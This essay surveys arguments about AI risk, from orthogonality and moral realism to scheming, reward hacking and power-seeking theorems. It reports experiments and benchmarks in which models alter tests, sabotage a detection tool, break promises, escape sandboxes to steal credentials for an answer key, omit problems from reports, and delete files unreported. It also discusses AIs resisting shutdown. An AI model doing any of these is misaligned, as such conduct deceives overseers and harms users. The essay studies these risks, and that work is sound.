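The psychologist Steven Pinker has been skeptical of these scenarios since at least 2018. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of them preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip maximizer. He returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast the blogger Scott Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence waits until people think they have made it safe, ends poverty, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

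Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems, bad at others, and able to learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes this as the first of his four arguments. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical review of the dispute, Robbins awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". Pinker's view is mainly an objection to exaggerated ideas of what intelligence can do. On the question of goals, it favors Bostrom's position, because there is no obvious reason why a mechanism for solving problems would be kind.

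The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and that nothing about intelligence makes such motives inevitable.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't have to bring a lust for power. But this is the orthogonality thesis applied to a single motive, and the same reasoning applies to compassion, which people also owe largely to natural selection. A machine could therefore lack our kindness as well as our cruelty. Pinker's objection works well against the idea that a machine would hate or envy people. It doesn't work against the paper-clip maximizer, or against the AI in *AI 2027*, which kills people because they have become an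 impediment. The fourth step considers whether a machine with no desire to dominate would still have a reason to seek power.

Bostrom uses the paper-clip maximizer as an example of a mind that could exist. It would be a preposterous forecast, since nobody is likely to build a superintelligence to make paper clips. But it works as an example because paper clips are harmless, so nobody can blame the disaster on an evil goal.

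### Could a machine question everything except its goal?

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument they reconstruct, but say the premises cannot be combined because they use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, people expect a superintelligence to escape control because they imagine general intelligence, a mind like ours but better at everything. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Humans can reason about ethics and revise their goals, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep a foolish goal forever, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would become a threat to humanity.

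Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the stories about AI risk, this machine can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary. To become dangerous, the machine has to think beyond the board and consider the wider world. They ask why a machine that can do that would not also consider whether its goal is worth having.

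The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could ask whether to keep its goal, but thinks it would usually decide to keep it. Suppose a paper-clip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has at that point is the number of paper clips. Switching would almost certainly mean fewer paper clips, so it doesn't switch. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting advanced agents to protect their final goals from change.

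A machine could have reason to change its goal without becoming any wiser. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paper-clip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paper clip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paper clips. The maximizer calculates that obeying leads to more paper clips, so it rewrites its goal.

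Müller and Cannon's examples of flexible human thinking fit this account better than their own. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess and a general who gives up a battle to win the war. Both drop one aim for another they already have. The adult cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning, and the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. If she did, she would probably think about her soldiers' lives or her country's future, which she also already cares about. An agent can therefore have one broad kind of intelligence, including the ability to examine its goals, and still keep those goals, so the charge that the argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence" fails.

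Häggström's reply also has a weakness, because it assumes a mind with one clear final goal. He admits that people may not have final goals, and he suspects that we change our aims so easily because we are confused about what we want. A trained AI might likewise have several vague or conflicting aims. If it did, thinking about them could change what it pursued, but not necessarily for the better, just as a person who thinks hard about conflicting loyalties can become kinder or more fanatical.

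The argument for danger also doesn't depend on a machine surpassing people at ethics. A system hopeless at moral reasoning would not count as generally intelligent in Müller and Cannon's sense, but it could still be dangerous if it was good enough at the abilities that decide who wins a conflict. Müller and Cannon concede part of this, saying that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also say that they could be wrong about the main argument and that the stakes make it worth investigating.

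### If there are moral truths

Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, provides the best reason to hope that a superintelligence would correct itself. If it is true, a mind that examined its goals could judge them by a standard other than its own wants. Intelligent minds can discover that there is no largest prime number, which is true whatever anyone prefers. If moral truths are similar, a superintelligence should discover them too. And if nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, the superintelligence would act on what it found.

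The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that makes this more persuasive. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He could be an excellent planner, but his preference still seems irrational. If it is, being rational involves more than choosing effective means, and a perfectly rational mind could not have just any goal.

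Bostrom replies that the man might be irrational without being unintelligent. He could be superb at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make a machine powerful, yet lack whatever faculty responds to reasons of this kind. Defining intelligence this way is legitimate, but the definition doesn't settle what would happen in practice. Perhaps any process that produced a brilliant general reasoner would also enable it to see what was wrong with ignoring Tuesdays.

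Comparing morality with mathematics gives some reason to doubt that great intelligence brings humane goals. Mathematical mistakes tend to lead to contradictions or failed predictions, so a system that keeps making them will do badly at many tasks. Moral mistakes need not lead to either, so a machine that placed no value on human life could still have perfectly consistent beliefs and build excellent bridges.

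Häggström says morality would change a superintelligence's goals only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to obey them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part. For people to be safe, the moral truths must also favor our survival. Someone who gave each of these four conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a chance of about 24%. That is too low to rely on, but high enough to matter to anyone who considers catastrophe nearly certain. Häggström is skeptical of the combination and concludes that the chance of its being true reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

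Now suppose that moral truths exist and a superintelligence can discover them, but knowing them doesn't motivate it. It could then understand ethics better than any human philosopher and still kill everyone. If Häggström's Go-playing machine were told that this would violate the Ten Commandments, it would agree but see no reason to care, because its only goal is to win at Go. Similarly, an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin may know that it is wrong. The machine's knowledge of ethics could even make it more dangerous, because it would know what to say to seem trustworthy. Its good answers to moral questions wouldn't be evidence that it would act morally.

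Moral truth might still be useful in that case. Arepo suggests that if it were fairly easy to define, developers could build an AI to care about it. They might then be able to give the AI the goal of doing what is right and let it work out the details, without writing a complete list of human values. They would still have to find a way to make it care, as they would with any other goal.

They might also regret succeeding. Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that obeyed this principle would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are almost certainly not that arrangement, so people would die along with everything else. If moral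 knowledge didn't compel the machine, its makers would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. As a compromise, Bostrom proposes turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and other animals.

Müller and Cannon also accept that morality might favor human extinction, and think there are some arguments for that view. They add that it would then make little sense to call extinction a risk. That may be right from the standpoint of the universe, but most people who ask whether superintelligence is dangerous want to know whether it might kill them.

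There are also possibilities between a mind that could keep almost any goal and one that must end up with the single correct morality. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path can end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends in the same place. There might instead be a handful of endpoints, some good for people and some terrible, and developers would then have to start the system close enough to a good one. Unless every path leads to the same place, the goals an AI ends up with depend on the goals it starts with, and those come from its training.

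## What goals does training give an AI?

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody knew how developers would build a superintelligence, so he and his critics mostly argued about which minds are possible. Developers now train AI systems, and the orthogonality thesis barely helps predict which goals training will produce, because a goal can be possible and still never result from training. The dispute has therefore moved to which goals training tends to give an AI.

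### Several goals with the same score

A score depends only on what a system does, and the same behavior can serve different goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Nobody could have noticed during training, because both goals led to the same moves and the same score. They led to different moves only when the coin was somewhere else.

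The same thing can happen when developers train a language model to write programs and score each program with automatic tests. At least three different aims would earn top marks:

| What the model aims at | When the tests are sound | When it could secretly alter the tests | When nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that works | Good program | Good program | Good program |
| A high score | Good program | Altered tests | Unpredictable |
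| Some unrelated goal, with high scores now so that training leaves that goal alone | Good program | Whatever looks best to the developers | Whatever serves the unrelated goal |

Developers can sometimes separate such goals by adding training situations in which the goals lead to different behavior. In the coin game, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough. The equivalent for the programming model would be to catch altered tests and penalize them. This stops the cheating but may not change the model's goal, because a model whose goal is a high score will also stop altering the tests once that lowers its score.

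Højmark and colleagues use the term "reward-seeking" for an AI's aim of getting high scores from whatever grades its behavior, whether or not that serves the user. This aim is hard to train away because an AI that has it will try to produce whichever behavior is scored highly.

### Can we count the bad goals?

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses an argument that the bottom row of the table is the most likely outcome. An AI schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Almost any long-term goal could give a capable AI a reason to do this, whereas an honest model scores well only if it has one of a small number of goals. More possible schemers than honest models would therefore score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. This counting argument is better than one that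 treats the AI's goal as drawn at random, because it counts only goals that would score well in training.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Its example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of possible ways to answer the rest has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give wrong answers to nearly every problem. If training picked one at random, the network would get the 992 problems right and fail on nearly all the others, but in reality networks learn to add.

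Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. Those networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, while an ordinary network got 98.5% of the new ones right. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad solutions, even though many are close by.

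Belrose and Pope say that both arguments wrongly treat every possibility as equally likely. A falling die can turn to any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their parody refutes any argument that simply counts solutions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others replied in the comments that the argument should instead count the network settings that produce each solution. Suppose 20 switches determine what a network does. A rule that takes 5 switches to specify leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 different settings produce it. A rule that takes 15 switches leaves 5 free, so 32 settings produce it, which makes the simpler rule 1,024 times as common. Addition is much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks learn to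 add.

If training favors simple goals, whether it favors bad ones depends on which goals are simple for a network. "Get a high score" looks simpler than "do what the user would want if she understood the situation", but nobody knows how many parameters a network would need to represent either. Some argue that training favors schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, because their goals can be simple. Belrose and Pope object that if "simple" just means "likely to result from training", this argument assumes what it is trying to show.

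In another reply, a commenter distinguishes memorizing from scheming. A network that has only memorized its training examples does badly on new ones. A capable schemer would do well on new problems too, because it has a reason to do well on anything that people score. Success on new problems therefore shows that a network's skills carry over, but not which goal those skills serve. The commenter accepts that this applies only to systems already capable of such deception. Deception also takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which may give honest solutions an advantage in training.

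*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that the counting argument works only if we have no good reason to think training selects for the goals we want. Whether the argument succeeds is therefore an empirical question. Pessimists need evidence that training tends to favor an unwanted goal over the intended one when both score well, and optimists need evidence of the opposite, beyond the fact that networks generalize.

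In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained simple AI agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and watched what they did in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the training environments largely determined which goals carried over. If the same is true of language models, it is a reason for concern, because the test that decides the score is very conspicuous in many training tasks.

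Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained systems have the kind of goals the argument needs. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many surgery plans, estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the software compared more plans, it would probably find ones that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrator.

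This is a useful warning against assuming that software with an objective will pursue it by every possible means. But the hospital software only ranks the plans it is given. An agent that works on a task for hours and looks for ways around obstacles behaves much more as if it had a goal, and experimenters can observe what that goal seems to be.

### What models learn when cheating pays

Training an AI to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. (A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not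 intend.) The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

Besides learning to write bad code, the model had apparently learned to act like an assistant who harms people. It could only do this if it had already learned to connect different kinds of bad behavior, probably from human writing. This suggests that training a model on flawed data can make it behave badly in other ways, but also that good behavior might spread in the same way.

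Betley's team chose harmful examples on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that something similar can happen when a model learns in training to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They first mixed invented papers and blog posts about ways to cheat into the model's pretraining text, at 1% of the total. One trick was to end a test program early with a signal that falsely reports success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that were open to these tricks and had been used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7.

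As the model learned to cheat, its scores for other kinds of misbehavior rose. It pretended to be aligned and cooperated with imaginary hackers. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did none of this in the same evaluations.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the wider misbehavior got worse when the researchers told the model not to cheat and it learned to cheat anyway. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable made the misbehavior much less common, even though the model still cheated. This fits the result with the security class, because a model that has permission to cheat learns to cheat without also learning to disobey.

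In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key, even after it had described the targets as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The model they started from never carried out unauthorized attacks. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to real incidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

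The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, or no harmful way to get a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond its current task, so its behavior seemed to fit the middle row of the table rather than the bottom one. The model was a deliberately bad case, but Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible picture of what ordinary training might have produced if Anthropic had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

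### Following the grader

These experiments show what models do, but finding out why is harder. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a good score act the same whenever the grader rewards help. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two goals by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each one further on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents. They didn't just tell the model what the grader wanted, because a capable model might suspect a test.

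In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Højmark and colleagues then compared how often each copy did the dishonest thing:

gap = (rate when the grader rewards completion) − (rate when the grader rewards honesty)

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The test was run on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved from the same reinforcement learning run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A model that follows its grader has a positive gap, and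 a model that follows OpenAI's leadership has a negative one.

The researchers also tested the method on three other models, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the correct target each time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, adds results for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. In one of them, the gap on a harmless question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed much less in the other, which had a weaker tendency to cheat.

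The o3 versions came from a run that aimed only at capability and had no safety training, so they were not the model customers used. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well, so that honesty is reassuring only if it is scored accurately.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that making training more varied, while keeping total computation the same, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

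Training on more kinds of task tends to favor general habits over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. If they divide these equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can help in 1,000 attempts. If they use 1,000 kinds, it can help in only 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, and so is working out what the user wants. These two habits earn different rewards only where the scoring is wrong, so which one training favors may depend mostly on how often developers reward the wrong thing.

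### Reasons to expect better

The models in the cheating experiments mostly behave well at the start, and a pessimist has to explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce minds with preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that they support this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. The analogy is weak in at least one respect, because our ancestors had no way to learn what evolution was selecting for, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they value and why.

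The text a model is trained on affects how it acts. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which only discussed whether Claude cheats, without showing any cheating, could make a model cheat more or less. Good behavior also carries over to new situations. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that chatbots taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow instructions in other languages. These findings make it less likely that training will give a model one of a vast number of possible alien goals, because training builds most easily on the ideas the model gets from human writing. They don't prove that a model cares about people.

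Developers can also train for good behavior directly. OpenAI researchers put models in realistic situations and rewarded them for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. On more than 80% of over 50 separate tests, these models did better than models given the same amount of other training. When Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Beneficial Trait RL*, they succeeded with one small open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

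AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could do this because each fault had a public test they could use to measure improvement, so they could not work the same way on a goal that no test can detect.

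The large differences between models are the clearest sign that developers' choices matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

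Greater capability doesn't seem to make cheating inevitable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is far stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash but cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it examined, but said that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

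Some of this cheating may come from confusion about the rules rather than from a bad goal. When UK AISI asked models about what they had done, the models often described it as allowed, and the institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. If so, clearer rules and more capable models would help.

A low rate of cheating by one agent may not last when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after they saw a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. An agent's aims therefore depend partly on what it sees around it, and Gray Swan's figures don't predict how a large team would behave.

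In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they were more likely not to mention that a problem, such as a missing file, had kept them from doing the work properly. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made these omissions much less common.

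OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects more strongly to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from numbers on everyday tasks. This is fair, because a reward-seeker would also do well on scored everyday tasks. The falling violation rates are good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they can measure it, but weaker evidence about why the models behave well.

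### Wrong goals or scattered mistakes?

The argument for danger requires an AI that pursues an unwanted goal consistently. Alexander Hägele and colleagues questioned this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They asked whether capable models fail by reliably aiming at the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. To find out, they gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

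error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its error is all bias. If it gives ten different wrong answers that scatter around the right one, its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

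On every task Hägele and colleagues tested, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but more incoherent in several other settings. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their view partly overlaps with Belrose and Pope's doubts about inner goals.

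But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large model has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although the large model has a fifth of the total error and is less erratic. A higher incoherence figure doesn't make the large model safe if its few remaining consistent errors concern something important, such as whether to obey its users.

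Most of the tasks also had a right answer, such as science questions and programming problems, and errors on those are weak evidence about a model's goals. Where experimenters tested for a goal, they found consistent behavior. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed its grader rewarded, and random failures would not follow that pattern. The model that Qi and colleagues trained carried out long series of attacks, all aimed at the answer key.

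Hägele and colleagues' finding is more persuasive about plans that take months, because a system that keeps losing track of its aim is unlikely to take over the world. But such a system would also lose track of useful plans, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. METR's figures on the length of tasks that agents can complete suggest that developers have been succeeding.

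### Why a superintelligence might turn out differently

All these results come from models whose work people or programs can mostly check. But if a superintelligence proposed an economic policy or a design for its successor, human graders might only be able to judge whether the proposal sounded right. Training would then reward proposals for sounding right, and developers might see excellent scores throughout.

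The outcome could be better than it sounds, because a much more capable system would be less likely to misunderstand what people want, and other AI systems could help people check its work. The experiments don't rule out this better outcome or show that reward-seeking must grow until it becomes dangerous. Training methods have changed a great deal since 2017, and a superintelligence might come from methods nobody has tested yet.

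Developers can't test what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to overpower people. In the coin game, the researchers found the unwanted goal by moving the coin, and fixed it by moving the coin during training. To do the same for a superintelligence, developers would have to give it that chance and see what it did. They can only simulate it, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

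## Would an AI with other goals seek power?

The fourth step of the argument for danger is that most goals make power useful, so a superintelligence would probably have reason to seek it. Cegłowski's counterexample is his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He says an AI might be just as unambitious and do almost nothing except persuade people to bring it brownies.

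He is right that intelligence doesn't require ambition. If almost any goal can go with great intelligence, so can the goal of being left alone. In MIRI's reply, Graves agrees that people are not maximizers and takes this as a sign that developers might be able to build advanced AI for limited tasks. But he doesn't expect this to happen by default, partly because maximizing is easier to specify than laziness. Game theory, economics and AI all rely on mathematics in which an agent maximizes some quantity, and nobody had an equally clear formula for stopping at a sensible point. Companies also have little reason to want an idle AI, since they earn more from one that solves more kinds of problems faster.

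Graves's point about specifying goals has weakened since 2017, because developers no longer write down the quantity that a system should maximize. But his point about profit has become stronger. Developers now train models to work on one task for hours or days, and a model that behaved like the roommate would score poorly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence lets such models solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused staff access to one of these models after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered.

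### Aiming for "good enough"

One obvious remedy is to build an agent that settles for "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An agent that maximizes paper clips looks for the plan that produces the most, whereas a satisficing agent with a target of 100 accepts any plan it expects to produce 100.

A designer trying to give an agent a limited goal can easily build a maximizer by accident, a problem Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. Suppose an agent wants to be as sure as possible that it has made at least 100 paper clips. It makes them in an hour, but it might have miscounted, so it counts again. It can then become slightly surer by buying better sensors, and surer still by guarding the paper clips against thieves. The agent is maximizing the probability that it has succeeded, and because that probability never quite reaches 100%, the agent always has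 a reason to do more.

An agent that is content with a 95% chance of success avoids this trap. But its rule excludes only plans that fall short of that target, so it permits taking over a steel company as readily as buying a box of paper clips. The agent would probably think of buying the box first, so satisficing should work fairly well for easy tasks. It gives much less protection when a task is so hard that every modest plan fails. A dependable limit would have to restrict the means as well as the result, for example by penalizing side effects.

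### Useful for almost any goal

An agent can seek power as a means to other goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that some means are useful for nearly every goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The simplest example is staying in operation. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom also lists keeping the same final goal, becoming smarter, and acquiring technology and resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that most or all such means are forms of power, because they increase what an agent can do.

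The philosopher David Thorstad, who also wrote the case against rapid self-improvement, thinks that people draw too much from this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Such agents would probably seek power.
- They would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

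The argument for danger depends on the last of these, but most of the reasons people give support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Nearly everyone seeks some money, few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. That is partly because they would fail, but Thorstad says most people also find the idea unappealing.

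Instrumental convergence gives an agent a motive to take power, but whether the agent acts on it depends on what else it cares about. The comparison with people is therefore reassuring only if AI systems share some of the values that keep people from taking power, and the previous step of the argument is that they might not.

### A theorem about staying switched on

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). To illustrate their reasoning, suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so assume that the values of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice three times in four. If staying on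 gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

The theorem doesn't depend on a particular distribution. For example, an agent that values being off at 10 and three other outcomes at 5, 2 and 1 wants to be off. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabeled copy of the futures open after another, then at least as many rearrangements of its values favor the first choice as favor the second.

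They measure an agent's power in a situation s by how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total value of the best plan that starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. In the example, suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. Its power is then 0.5 if it is off, the average of one random value, and 0.75 if it is on, the average of the highest of three random values.

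These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent's world has a finite number of states, its goal is a sum of rewards for the states it visits, and it always finds the best plan. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Most importantly, any given value is equally likely to be assigned to any outcome.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent find the best plan. They require only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that its choices change to match when the outcomes swap values. Many satisficing agents qualify. Suppose an agent is content with either of the two best outcomes and picks between them at random. Shutdown is among the best two in half of the 24 orders, and the agent picks it in half of those cases. It therefore stays on three times in four, as often as a maximizer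 does. If it chose to be off whenever that was good enough, it would stay on only half the time, but someone would have to give it that preference.

### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad's simplest objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for it. They define power as just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that put itself in the best position to save the whales would also be seeking power. The objection is correct, but an agent that resists shutdown is still a problem, because people ordinarily deal with a faulty machine by switching it off.

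Thorstad's cleverest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In the original example, most agents avoid shutdown because it is only one outcome and the alternative offers three. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If there are 97 ways of counting sheep and three outcomes in the outside world, the same reasoning implies that 97% of agents would rather count sheep. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This is implausible, because a sensible agent would see that the 97 outcomes are nearly the same and value them about equally. But if agents value similar outcomes similarly, we have to know something about their values before we can count outcomes.

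Dreamland shows that "three times in four" is not a forecast about any real machine. But it doesn't refute the more modest claim that an agent that cares about something in the outside world can usually do more about it while it is running. One exception is when a better system is ready to take over the same job. An agent that cares only about the job should then welcome its own shutdown.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If the list also includes blackmailing and murdering her, most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, yet he is no more likely to commit one. The counting arguments about training have the same weakness.

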